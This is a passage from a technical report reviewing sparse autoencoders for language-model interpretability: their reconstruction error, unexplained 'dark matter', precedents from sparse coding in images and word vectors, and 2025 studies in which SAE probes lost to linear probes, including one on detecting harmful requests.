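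Shrinkage of active latents is unlikely to explain most of the reconstruction error in Claude 3 Sonnet. If every activation were 10% too low and nothing else went wrong, the reconstruction would be about 0.9 times the original, and only about 1% of the variance would be unexplained, because the error is squared. For shrinkage alone to leave 35% of the variance unexplained, activations would have to be 59% too low.

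Shrinkage can still do a lot of harm indirectly. Researchers can reduce it by lowering λ, but then more latents become active, which raises L0 and makes the code harder to interpret. This fits the result for Gated SAEs.

### What one encoder pass misses

In the worked example with three directions in a plane, the SAE missed the second of two features. The encoder did not cause this, since with λ = 1 the best possible code also leaves the second latent at zero. Activating that latent would increase the penalty by more than it would reduce the reconstruction error.

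Lowering the penalty shows the encoder's own limits. With λ = 0.2, every offset becomes −0.1. For the same activation, x = (1.4, 0.8), the correct code is (2, 1, 0), but the encoder now returns (1.3, 0, 0) and misses the second feature again.

Classical sparse coding would treat this answer as a first guess and correct it:

- Subtract the current reconstruction from x. What remains is (1.4, 0.8) − 1.3 × (1, 0) = (0.1, 0.8).
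- Take the inner product of the remainder with each direction, which gives 0.1, 0.58 and −0.7.
- Add these to the current code, subtract 0.1 from each entry and set negative results to zero. The new code is (1.3, 0.48, 0).

The second latent is now active, because the first latent's contribution no longer hides it. Repeating these steps leads to (1.75, 0.75, 0), where the right latents are active. Both values are 0.25 too low, compared with λ/2 = 0.1 for a single latent, because the two directions partly cancel. Shrinkage can therefore be worse when directions overlap.

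This procedure is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), which usually takes smaller steps than in this example. A faster version, FISTA, also uses momentum from earlier steps. If ISTA starts from a code of zeros, its first step is the same calculation that the encoder performs in this example, so a simple SAE encoder amounts to ISTA stopped after one step.

An SAE may also learn encoder directions that differ from its decoder directions, which helps. If the second latent's encoder uses the direction (0, 1.25) with no offset, it returns exactly 1 for x = (1.4, 0.8). Similarly, Bricken and colleagues found that their base64 latents had similar decoder directions but encoder directions that were further apart, which helped keep the latents from responding to one another's inputs. In a replication, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder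 and decoder directions.

But the new encoder direction fails when the second feature occurs with the third. If both are present at strength 1, then x = (−1.2, 0), and the inner product with (0, 1.25) is 0 instead of 1. One inner product followed by ReLU cannot give the correct strength of the second feature for both pairs, because that strength is 1.25x₂ when it occurs with the first feature and −0.83x₁ + 0.63x₂ when it occurs with the third.

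O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved a general version of this in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. An encoder made of one linear map and one simple nonlinearity must get some codes wrong, even with the correct dictionary, if at least two features can be active at once, there are more features than dimensions, and the dictionary meets the conditions under which sparse recovery is possible. The linear map sends activations with n entries into a space of at most n dimensions, and ReLU, which acts on each latent separately, cannot undo the resulting overlaps. The theorem shows that this amortisation gap is never zero, but not how large it is on the combinations of features that actually occur.

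Engineers had met the same limit much earlier. Gregor and LeCun's 2010 network for predicting sparse codes turns each step of ISTA into a layer and learns the weights instead of computing them from the dictionary. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, 10 to 20 such layers match over 100 steps of FISTA. An SAE encoder has only one layer, so readers of the 2010 paper would have expected some loss of accuracy, though not how large it would be for language models.

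### Why Anthropic chose a weak encoder

Bricken and colleagues, whose paper began the scale-up of sparse autoencoders, acknowledged the amortisation gap in their own method. Their appendix describes the encoder as "a linear, amortized approximation to more powerful sparse coding algorithms".

Part of the reason was the amount of computation required. One step of ISTA takes roughly as much computation as one pass through an SAE, so using a hundred steps to process each of 8 billion activations would have taken about a hundred times as much. The team also wrote that, in its earlier work, standard dictionary learning methods had "significant issues with overfitting".

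The other reason was that a stronger method might find features the language model cannot use. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that an SAE closely resembles a language model's MLP layers, which process each token's activation separately. An SAE should therefore be about as good as such a layer at picking features out of superposition. A feature that only a long optimisation can find might be a property of the data that the model never uses.

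This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in the worst case, but ISTA and FISTA solve the easier L1 problem, and a model with dozens of layers could do ten rounds of correction. The argument is stronger for the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, where almost nothing follows the activations except a linear map to the output, than for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. O'Neill and colleagues called the restriction to simple encoders "overly restrictive", since several rounds of attention and further computation have already shaped a transformer's activations.

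They also tested this by training three methods, with 16,896 latents each, on activations from GPT-2 Small: an ordinary SAE, an SAE whose encoder had an extra hidden layer, and an iterative sparse coding method. A language model wrote descriptions of 500 latents per method, and a second copy of the model used them to predict which texts would activate each latent. The median F1 score of these predictions was about 0.6 for both the ordinary SAE and the iterative method, and 0.83 for the SAE with the larger encoder.

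O'Neill and colleagues conclude that interpretability does not require a simple encoder. Their result supports that, but Anthropic had a different concern, that a latent could have a clear description and still represent something the language model never uses. Testing for that would mean changing the latents and checking whether the model's predictions change as the descriptions suggest. The iterative method is also a weak point in the comparison, because the team said it had not optimised the method for an experiment of this size.

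The larger encoder reduced the reconstruction error from 0.061 to 0.055 of the total, with slightly fewer active latents. That is a worthwhile gain, but about 90% of the error remained.

### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

If the encoder caused most of the error, a better encoder should reduce it even with the same dictionary. Joshua Engels, Logan Smith and Max Tegmark tested this on Gemma 2 9B in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They kept the decoders from Google DeepMind's released SAEs and replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, an iterative method that adds one latent at a time. For each input, they used the same number of active latents as the original SAE. The unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5%.

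Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoder with FISTA and got a similar result. They used artificial data, so they could also check whether the codes were right. They scored each method by the average correlation between the true strengths of the features and the activations of the matching latents, with 1 as a perfect score. On feature combinations missing from the training data, most SAEs scored between about 0.15 and 0.4, whether the codes came from the encoder or FISTA. Classical dictionary learning, which runs FISTA throughout training and updates the dictionary between runs, scored between 0.75 and 0.95 when the number of features was small. FISTA with the true dictionary scored nearly 1.

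Most of the learned directions were simply wrong, and no encoder can compensate for that, which is why the team blamed the dictionary.

However, swapping the encoder after training doesn't rule out the original encoder as a cause. An SAE learns its dictionary from the codes that its encoder produces, so an encoder that keeps activating the wrong latents will also make the learned directions less accurate. Replacing it with FISTA afterwards leaves those directions unchanged. The strong results for classical dictionary learning fit this explanation, because that method uses accurate codes from the start. In the artificial tests of O'Neill and colleagues, methods with better encoders also learned dictionaries about 10% closer to the true one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues allow for this explanation by attributing the problem to the "amortisation of dictionary learning" rather than the amortisation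 of inference.

But a weak encoder doesn't always ruin the dictionary. TopK SAEs use the same kind of single-pass encoder, yet with 100 true features they learned directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, and scored about 0.87 on the new combinations. The way an SAE enforces sparsity therefore matters as well.

With 5,000 features, every method failed, including classical dictionary learning. Barin-Pacela and colleagues take this as evidence that dictionary learning does not scale, but they used only 5,000 training samples. With ten features active per sample, each feature appeared about ten times on average. Anthropic's SAEs were trained on billions of samples. In another test with 100 features, increasing the samples from 100 to 1,000 raised the score of classical dictionary learning from about 0.5 to 0.98, so too little data may explain much of the failure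 with 5,000 features.

Together, these experiments weaken the claim that a reader of Gregor and LeCun could have predicted what went wrong. Their 2010 paper dealt with predicting codes for an existing dictionary, which accounts for a small share of the error on real activations. A larger share comes from learning the dictionary and its codes together, the problem for which the older literature had the fewest guarantees.

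### Errors that matter to the model

Early in 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced a language model's activations with SAE reconstructions and, separately, with the original activations moved the same distance in a random direction. The reconstructions damaged the model's predictions more. He called the SAE errors pathological, since an SAE that lost only unimportant detail should have done less harm than random noise.

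Engels and colleagues report that two later studies found that the difference disappears with a better comparison. Stefan Heimersheim worked on both, one with Jake Mendel and one with Daniel Lee. They moved activations in the direction of the difference between two real activations, and this did about as much damage as the SAE. The likely reason is that activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A random direction mostly points where real activations hardly vary, and the model makes little use of it.

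The SAE's errors are therefore not unusually harmful, but this suggests that the SAE leaves out the kind of activity the model uses rather than noise. Gurnee published his result before the second cut-off date, so people knew by May 2024 that the size of the error understated its effect.

### Dark matter

Engels and colleagues examined the part of a model's activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct. They studied released SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. These SAEs use JumpReLU or TopK, which have no L1 penalty, so their error was not ordinary L1 shrinkage.

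They first tried to predict the error from the original activation with a linear map, which worked better than they had expected. Depending on the SAE, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. A linear probe predicted the squared length of the error even better, explaining between 70% and 95% of its variance across most layers and SAEs. Large SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

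A linear map can predict the error well if the SAE consistently fails to reproduce certain parts of activation space. Engels and colleagues call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. As SAEs grew, the total error fell, but the nonlinear error in the middle layers stayed about the same if the number of active latents did not change.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, they fitted a curve to the unexplained share of the variance at different dictionary sizes W:

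unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

The second term shrinks as the dictionary grows, so it represents features that a larger SAE would learn. The constant does not shrink. Nonlinear error accounts for 0.122 of it and linear error for the remaining 0.064. The formula gives the following shares of the total variance:

| Latents | Features not yet learned | Lasting linear error | Nonlinear error | Total unexplained |
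|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 12% | 6% | 12% | 31% |
| 1,048,576 | 3% | 6% | 12% | 22% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 6% | 12% | 19% |

Anthropic's explanation was that the SAEs had not yet learned enough features. This accounts for about 40% of the error in the smallest of these SAEs and only 15% in the one with a million latents. Gao and colleagues had also needed a constant term to describe how error falls with dictionary size. They suggested that some of the activation might have a denser structure, such as random noise, which a few latents reproduce poorly no matter how large the dictionary is.

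The bottom row of the table is an extrapolation that depends on the limit of 60 active latents. Nonlinear error fell when SAEs used more active latents. If Gemma 2 9B typically has 200 features active on a token, an SAE limited to 60 must omit many of them, however large its dictionary. Part of the constant could then be ordinary features omitted because of the sparsity the researchers chose.

Engels and colleagues looked for signs that nonlinear error differs in kind from linear error. They took one SAE with about 16,000 latents and trained a new SAE on each part of its error. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. Both differences were in the expected direction but small. Nonlinear error affected the model's predictions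 about as much as its size would suggest, so the model does not seem to treat it as noise.

They could predict between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error from the outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the model, but most of that error remains unidentified.

Several people had suggested possible causes in advance. In December 2022, Conjecture listed irreducible noise and features without a fixed direction among the possible reasons for its poor results on a real model. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues suggested that some features might be continuous families, or "manifolds", rather than single directions. Compass directions are an example, since they form a circle.

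However, a circle alone would not produce a constant error, because the error falls as latents are added. If an SAE uses one latent at a time to represent points on a circle, 12 evenly spaced latents leave about 2.3% of the variance unexplained, and 24 leave about 0.6%. With two latents active at once, the reconstruction can be perfect. A manifold with many more dimensions would need far more latents, so its error would fall much more slowly and could look constant over the range of SAE sizes researchers have tried.

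By the standard used here, people had stated these causes as possibilities before the scale-up, but nobody had forecast how much error they would leave. The problem is serious because a fifth of the variance was left unexplained, with no sign that a larger dictionary would recover it. Researchers learned this only by training SAEs of many sizes and fitting the trend.

### What sparse models of images left behind

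Vision scientists had already found that sparse linear models describe natural images less completely than their results suggest. Independent component analysis (ICA), a method related to sparse coding, looks for directions along which the data vary as independently as possible. When applied to photographs, both methods produce the striped patches mentioned earlier. These patches resemble the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to most strongly, so it was natural to assume that they captured most of the structure in images.

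In 2006 Matthias Bethge compared ICA with much simpler methods that only remove correlations between pairs of pixels and produce no realistic patches. ICA's additional gain in independence was always below 2%. In 2009 Jan Eichhorn, Fabian Sinz and Bethge repeated the comparison with three different measures and again found only a small advantage. They also found that a model with just two parameters fitted the images better than ICA. After pairwise correlations were removed, this model treated all directions alike and described only how the overall strength of the signal varied from one image patch to another.

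These results are a reason not to judge a decomposition by how meaningful its parts look. The striped patches were interpretable and matched biology, but they added little to a statistical description of the images. Researchers who judged SAEs in 2023 by the clarity of their latents could have learned from this.

The comparison with reconstruction error is loose, because the version of ICA in these studies has as many directions as dimensions and so reconstructs every image exactly. It misses the relationship between its components, which continue to vary together. In a paper for a 2007 conference, Pierre Garrigues and Bruno Olshausen reported that the activations in a sparse code for images also remained strongly dependent on one another, although sparse coding assumes that they are independent. They added connections between dictionary elements to capture this dependence, and in 2010 they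 proposed a version in which groups of elements share a common strength.

For SAEs, the closest equivalent is structure between latents that a list of the latents does not show. For example, Engels et al. (2024) found that some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. An SAE can reconstruct this circle with several latents, each of which may have a sensible label such as "Monday" or "Friday". The reconstruction error would be close to zero, but the labels would not show that the days form a cycle.

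## Sparse codes as classifier inputs before 2023

Of the three shortfalls, the weak results on practical tasks have the most direct precedents. Computer vision researchers were feeding sparse codes to classifiers by 2007, and language researchers were doing the same with sparse codes of word vectors by 2015. This work could have supported either optimism or doubt, depending mostly on what the sparse codes were compared with.

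### Few labels, many unlabelled examples

Raina, Battle and colleagues (2007), in *Self-Taught Learning*, proposed learning a dictionary from a large amount of unlabelled data only loosely related to the task, then training a standard classifier on the sparse codes of a few labelled examples. They reported that the codes significantly improved classification. SAE probing uses the same method, with activations from general text as the unlabelled data.

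Sparse coding had worked less well on text, and some of the same researchers returned to the problem in *Exponential Family Sparse Coding with Applications to Self-taught Learning* (Lee, Raina and colleagues, 2009). Ordinary sparse coding minimises squared error, which suits continuous data better than word counts, so they also tried a version based on the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. They learned 600 directions from 470,000 news articles and used them to classify web pages and newsgroup posts. The table gives the average error rates.

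| Labelled documents | Word counts | Ordinary sparse codes | Word counts and ordinary codes | Poisson sparse codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29.6% | 31.2% | 26.4% | 25.4% |
| 10 | 24.3% | 26.1% | 22.7% | 18.9% |
| 20 | 18.4% | 21.4% | 17.6% | 15.2% |

On their own, ordinary sparse codes did worse than the word counts they came from. Adding them to the counts helped, so they made some useful information easier to use but lost some of the rest. The Poisson codes did best throughout, which suggests the main problem was a poor match between the method and the data. *Projecting Assumptions* makes much the same argument about SAEs.

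The advantage could also disappear with more labelled examples. In a second task, recognising cars in laser scans, Poisson codes cut the error from 34.2% to 23.7% with four training examples. With 20 examples, their error was slightly higher than that of the raw scans, at 19.2% against 18.4%.

### Sparse codes for recognising objects

Early image results looked impressive partly because they were compared with weak baselines. A common test was Caltech-101, a set of pictures in 101 categories, with 30 labelled training images per category. In a 2007 talk, Yann LeCun reported a score of only 20% for a neural network trained on those labels alone. The same year, Ranzato, Huang and colleagues reached 54% with sparse features learned without labels, in *Unsupervised Learning of Invariant Feature Hierarchies with Applications to Object Recognition*.

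The best-known success came in 2009, from Yang, Yu and colleagues, in *Linear Spatial Pyramid Matching Using Sparse Coding for Image Classification*. They started from a standard recipe with four steps:

- Describe small patches of the image with SIFT, a hand-designed summary of 128 numbers.
- Encode each description using a dictionary.
- Pool the codes, which means combining them across each region of the image.
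- Give the pooled codes to a classifier.

The usual encoder was vector quantisation, which replaces each description with the nearest dictionary entry. Yang and colleagues used sparse codes instead, with about ten of 1,024 entries active. With a linear classifier, accuracy on Caltech-101 rose from 58.8% to 73.2%. Vector quantisation reached only 64.0% even with a slower, nonlinear classifier. On a set of 15 kinds of scene, sparse codes scored 80.3%, compared with 65.3% and 76.7% for the two versions of vector quantisation. (Other researchers had published 81.4% for the nonlinear version, which the team could not reproduce.)

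This was a real improvement, but over an even sparser code rather than a dense one. Vector quantisation has one active entry, the fewest possible, so the experiment showed that ten active entries worked better than one. The team also changed the pooling step to keep the largest activation in each region instead of the average. When they averaged the sparse codes, accuracy on Caltech-101 was 66.7%, so nearly half of the improvement came from the change in pooling.

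Sparse coding still had a good reputation in 2013, when Johnson and Corcoran wrote in *Switched linear coding with rectified linear autoencoders* that it achieved state-of-the-art results on many tasks, with dictionaries learned in many different ways. They cited a 2011 paper by Adam Coates and Andrew Ng, which had found that the choice of dictionary hardly mattered.

### Encoder or dictionary?

Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, combined many ways of obtaining a dictionary with many ways of encoding images. One of their encoders, the soft threshold, takes the inner product of the input with each dictionary direction, subtracts a fixed amount and sets negative results to zero. Johnson and Corcoran point out that this is the same as the encoder of a ReLU autoencoder whose hidden units all have the same offset. The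 soft threshold is therefore very close to the encoder of a simple SAE.

The next table shows some of their accuracies on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Each dictionary had 1,600 directions.

| Source of the dictionary | Sparse coding encoder | Soft threshold encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 74.0% | 73.2% |
| Randomly chosen image patches | 76.6% | 78.1% |
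| Sparse autoencoder | 76.5% | 76.7% |
| Sparse coding | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Vector quantisation | 78.7% | 78.9% |

Coates and Ng found that patches cut at random from the training images, with no learning, made nearly as good a dictionary as sparse coding did. The patches also did at least as well as the dictionary from a sparse autoencoder, an older type with a different activation function. Coates and Ng concluded that a dictionary only needs to cover the input space roughly.

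The simple encoder's success was encouraging for SAEs. Denil and de Freitas (2012), in *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding*, helped to explain it by showing that soft-threshold features approximately solve a sparse coding problem with non-negative activations. But if a dictionary of random patches works this well for classifying images, high accuracy is poor evidence that a dictionary has found the true components of the data. This was a reason in 2023 to be wary of using classification scores to judge whether SAE latents were a model's real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues found a similar problem in 2026, when their partly random SAEs scored almost as well on sparse probing as fully trained ones.

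The encoder mattered more when labels were scarce. On Caltech-101, with a dictionary learned by sparse coding, full optimisation for each input gave 72.6% accuracy and the soft threshold gave 67.7%. Coates and Ng recovered about half the difference by adjusting the threshold for each input so that exactly 20 entries were active, which is close to what a TopK SAE does. On STL-10, which also has few labels, full optimisation gave 59.0% and the soft threshold 54.9%.

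In this experiment, the iterative encoder had the advantage when labels were scarce, and SAEs do not use one. The older results therefore give less support than they seem to for Kantamneni and colleagues' later hope that SAE probes would do well with few labels.

### Does sparsity itself help?

Coates and Ng mostly compared one sparse code with another. In *Are Sparse Representations Really Relevant for Image Classification?* (2011), Rigamonti, Brown and Lepetit made the more basic comparison between sparse and dense codes from the same dictionary. They complained that a 2010 review by John Wright, Yi Ma and others had relied on only a few experiments to claim that sparsity helps classification.

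Their system slid a set of small filters across each image, then passed on either the filters' raw responses or a sparse version of them, computed by optimisation. The raw responses did at least as well on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-101, and accuracy fell steeply as the codes became sparser. On CIFAR-10 images with very little noise, the raw responses scored 69.4%. Sparse codes scored 68.7% when 83% of their entries were nonzero, and 54.4% when 11% were.

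Sparsity did help in learning the filters, since those learned with a sparsity penalty beat random ones even when the classifier used their raw responses. Rigamonti and colleagues noted that Ranzato and colleagues had already observed in 2007 that strong sparsity was important for learning features but harmful for classifying with them. For SAEs, this would suggest using the decoder directions but not the sparse activations, for example by projecting a dense activation onto a latent's decoder direction.

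Rigamonti and colleagues also compared two algorithms for computing sparse codes. At the same number of nonzero entries (L0), the two reconstructed images about equally well, but codes from one gave much lower classification accuracy. The team suspected that this algorithm concentrated on details peculiar to each image. This result was an early sign that comparing reconstruction at equal L0, as researchers often did with SAEs, can miss large differences in usefulness.

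The type of noise affected which input worked better. With strong random noise in every pixel, sparse codes scored up to 63.5% and raw responses 60.3%. With one to three random lines drawn across each image, raw responses scored 35.2%, while sparse codes scored 33.5% at a mild setting and 15.1% at a severe one, because their few active entries represented the lines. A sparse code keeps the features that contribute most to reconstructing the input, which may not be the ones a classifier needs.

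The paper reporting this finding has 174 citations, according to the University of Bath's research portal. The finding seemed to conflict with results that Coates and Ng published the same year. To find out why, Rigamonti, Lepetit and colleagues reran Coates and Ng's code in *On the Relevance of Sparsity for Image Classification* (2014). With the original settings, removing the threshold lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 75.8%, so sparsity did help. Coates and Ng had encoded overlapping patches, which describe the same pixels many times. With greyscale images and patches that did not overlap, the benefit disappeared. It returned when the team used only 500 labelled images per category. Sparsity therefore seemed to help when the features were redundant or labels were scarce, but not in general.

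Face recognition researchers had a similar dispute. In 2009 Wright, Ma and their co-authors proposed representing a photograph of a face as a sparse combination of training photographs of many people, then identifying the person whose photographs in that combination best matched it. A separate sparse term absorbed pixels that were corrupted or hidden, for example by a scarf. In 2011 Qinfeng Shi and co-authors argued that face data do not have the sparsity the method assumes, so the recovery theorems do not apply. They reported that ordinary least squares, with no sparsity penalty, was faster and more accurate.

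The same year, Lei Zhang, Meng Yang and Xiangchu Feng attributed the method's success to using everyone's photographs together, not to the L1 penalty. Wright, Ma and their colleagues defended sparsity, especially when parts of a face were hidden or corrupted. The dictionary consisted of labelled photographs, so the dispute has little bearing on learned features. But the critics tested the sparsity assumption on the data and compared the method with a simpler one, as SAE researchers did in 2025.

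### Sparse word vectors

Word vectors are a closer precedent because, like the activations SAEs are trained on, they come from a trained model that has organised its input. *Projecting Assumptions* lists three studies of word vectors among the forerunners of SAEs, and Kantamneni and colleagues cite one of these and a study of a transformer. Only two of the four studies compared sparse codes with the original dense vectors on a range of practical tasks, and the results of both favoured the sparse codes.

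In 2015 Manaal Faruqui and co-authors converted existing word vectors into sparse codes at least ten times as long, then tested both on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence or the topic of a newsgroup post. The sparse codes did better on average. In 2018 Anant Subramanian and co-authors introduced SPINE, which uses an autoencoder to make word vectors sparse and is effectively an early SAE. They reported that its codes were much easier for people to interpret than the original vectors and did better on a set of benchmark tasks.

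In 2018, Sanjeev Arora and co-authors showed that the vector of an ambiguous word such as "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses. They used sparse coding to recover these sense vectors from a dictionary of about 2,000 directions, and tested whether the directions matched the senses people recognise. They did not test whether sparse codes made better inputs for classifiers.

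Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the transformer BERT in 2021. They interpreted individual directions mostly by looking at the texts that activated them, but they also ran one small classification test, which asked whether the word "left" is a verb in a given sentence. A classifier that used the activation of a single direction did about as well as a version of BERT trained to tag parts of speech. This result was encouraging for sparse probes, but it covered only one word and a direction that the team had already identified as relevant. The test also did not include a comparison with a linear probe on the whole activation, on which SAEs later did poorly.

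Someone relying on the closest precedents would therefore have expected SAE latents to match or beat dense activations. But the successes with word vectors may have an explanation that does not apply to SAEs. Faruqui and his co-authors represented a sentence by the average of its word vectors, and averaging loses information that encoding each word sparsely first can preserve.

Suppose one entry of a word vector is 1 for strongly positive words, −1 for strongly negative ones and 0 for neutral ones. A sentence with one positive and one negative word averages to 0, the same as a sentence of neutral words. If a sparse code gives positive and negative words a latent each, the first sentence averages to (0.5, 0.5) and the second to (0, 0), so a linear classifier can tell them apart. The gain comes from applying a nonlinear step before averaging, and it does not require the latents to be the true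 components of meaning.

The image systems also encoded many patches before pooling them. Kantamneni and colleagues instead used the activation at the last token in their main experiments. This involved no averaging, so a linear probe could use everything in the activation.

### From pixels to activations

Raw pixels are hard to classify with a linear rule because the same object can appear in many positions, sizes and colours. A sparse code helps by giving a linear classifier many nonlinear features. A language model's activation has already passed through many nonlinear layers, and a linear probe can often detect concepts in it directly. The main benefit of sparse coding for image classification is therefore much smaller for language model activations.

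What an SAE loses is easy to write down. A linear probe computes w·x, where w is its list of weights. Since x is the reconstruction plus the error, and the reconstruction is Dz + b₀, this is

w·x = (w·d₁)z₁ + (w·d₂)z₂ + … + w·b₀ + w·(x − x̂)

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. A probe on all the latents can copy everything except the last term, the part of the answer that lies in the reconstruction error. A probe on 16 latents also has to do without the contributions of all the others. To win, it has to gain more from the nonlinear encoder, or from having fewer weights to fit, than it loses through these missing terms.

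The older experiments did not settle which would be larger. Most of them compared sparse codes with a weak baseline, and the one that used dense features from the same dictionary found no benefit on ordinary images. Computer vision soon moved to pretrained neural networks, the kind of baseline that SAEs would later face. *Table of results for Caltech 101 dataset*, an online compilation, lists 2013 scores of 83% for a system built on dictionary learning and 86.5% for a neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled images. The extra labels make the comparison unequal, but a language model's activations have a similar advantage from the model's own training.

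On this report's grading scale, earlier work at most implied the weak probing results. Researchers had stated by 2011 that sparse codes could hurt classification, but they were writing about images, and the evidence from word vectors suggested that sparse codes could help. There was a fairly strong case for doubting that they would help when labels were plentiful, but when labels were scarce, a well-read researcher would probably have shared Kantamneni and colleagues' mistaken hope that they would.

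The older work offers the least evidence about unfamiliar data, where the DeepMind team hoped sparse probes would do better. Raina and colleagues allowed the dictionary's training data to differ from the task's data, but this differs from training a classifier on one kind of data and testing it on another. The noise experiments came closer to that test, because random lines resemble the accidental patterns that can mislead a probe. In those experiments, the sparse codes did worse than the dense responses.

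## The negative results on downstream tasks

Between January and March 2025, three groups published comparisons of SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, and SAEs lost most of them. Some of these losses followed from what an SAE is. But people who knew SAEs well had expected them to win some of the comparisons, and had a reasonable argument for expecting this.

### What researchers had reason to expect

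With familiar data and plenty of labels, a probe on SAE latents should do worse than a linear probe on the activations, because it cannot use what the SAE leaves out.

The argument could go the other way on unfamiliar data, because a linear probe has many adjustable weights. An activation in Google's Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries, so a linear probe has 3,584 weights. In 1965 Thomas Cover showed that a large linear classifier can almost always fit arbitrary labels if it has fewer than two training examples per weight. Google DeepMind's training set had 4,046 examples, or about 1.1 per weight, so a linear probe could probably have fitted it perfectly even with random labels.

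A probe limited to 20 latents has nothing like this freedom, which is why the DeepMind team hoped it would transfer better.

However, this argument has a gap, which Smith and colleagues described after their experiment. Besides the true signal, a probe can learn noise (chance patterns in the training examples) or spurious correlations (patterns that hold throughout the familiar data but not elsewhere). Using few latents protects mainly against noise, since a single latent may be enough to capture a spurious correlation. Having enough data also protects mainly against noise.

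In the team's own data, for example, the harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, and one of the best latents for telling them apart seemed to respond to question marks. The team found this by inspecting the latents and removed such formatting differences before the main experiment. This also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts, so the final comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed.

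### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues wanted a task that mattered outside interpretability and on which SAEs might have an advantage. They chose detecting whether a user was asking for something harmful, regardless of whether the model complied. They would have considered it a good sign if SAEs had come close to the baseline in a different way, even without beating it.

The training data mixed harmful and harmless requests from public datasets. The team disguised some harmful requests by adding text of the kind people use to get around a model's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). It also made some harmless prompts look harmful, for example by asking only how many words a harmful passage contained. The out-of-distribution (OOD) set used different datasets, with disguises and harmless tasks that did not appear in training. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples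 similar to the training data, and 3,850 OOD examples.

The score was the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both familiar sets and more than 0.999 on the OOD set, so its freedom to learn the wrong pattern barely lowered its score.

No single SAE latent could fit even the training data, and the team then tried sets of 2 to 50. About 20 latents were enough to fit the training data, and probes using that many also did well on held-out examples from the same distribution. On the OOD set, they still did worse than the linear probe, though generally not by much.

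The team checked whether the SAEs had been trained on the wrong kind of text. Google DeepMind had trained the original SAEs on ordinary documents formatted as user prompts, not on real conversations. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed about half the gap. Adding the probing data to the fine-tuning made no clear difference.

Another experiment helps explain the result. The team trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. This probe could use every latent, so any drop in performance had to come from what the SAE left out.

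| SAE | AUC lost on familiar test data | AUC lost on OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The usual argument about lost information mattered most on unfamiliar data, where the team had hoped that SAEs would win. The missing information hardly mattered on familiar data, but with the original SAE the loss was about 27 times as large on the OOD set. One possible reason is that many directions separate harmful from harmless prompts in the training data, so a probe can manage without some of them. Fewer of those directions may still work on new disguises, so each missing one would do more harm to the probe's performance. The SAE may also reconstruct unusual prompts less accurately.

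### Two models and 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on 113 tasks, which reduces the risk that their results reflect a single task poorly suited to SAEs. Each task had two possible answers, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence logically followed from another. They used Gemma 2 9B for their main results and repeated the central ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

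The five baselines were logistic regression (the usual linear probe), logistic regression on a compressed version of the activation, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks. The SAE probes used logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

If researchers try many SAE probes and report the best test score, some will beat the baselines by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they chose the best baseline on validation data and recorded its test score. They then added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the selection. Any increase in the test score is the practitioner's gain from having SAEs available.

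With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The team had expected this and went on to test four harder situations.

| Situation | What the team changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
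| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped at random | SAE probe no better on average than logistic regression |
| Unfamiliar data | Eight datasets with translations, altered names or harder examples | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

In the tests with wrong labels and unfamiliar data, the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The validation data no longer resembled the test data, so it would have been a poor basis for choosing the best method.

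The team used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, but SAE probes might have done better at another layer. To give SAEs a fair chance, the team chose those with the highest L0, which made better probes. Sparser codes did worse, as in the 2011 image experiments. The team also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant, so more than a year of work on the method had produced little measurable benefit for this task.

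### How the early successes disappeared

At first, SAEs seemed to have an advantage when the relevant information was spread over a whole text. In October 2024, Trenton Bricken and other Anthropic researchers reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed linear probes at detecting misuse related to biology. They gave the SAE probes each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, and the linear probes the highest value of each entry in the raw activations.

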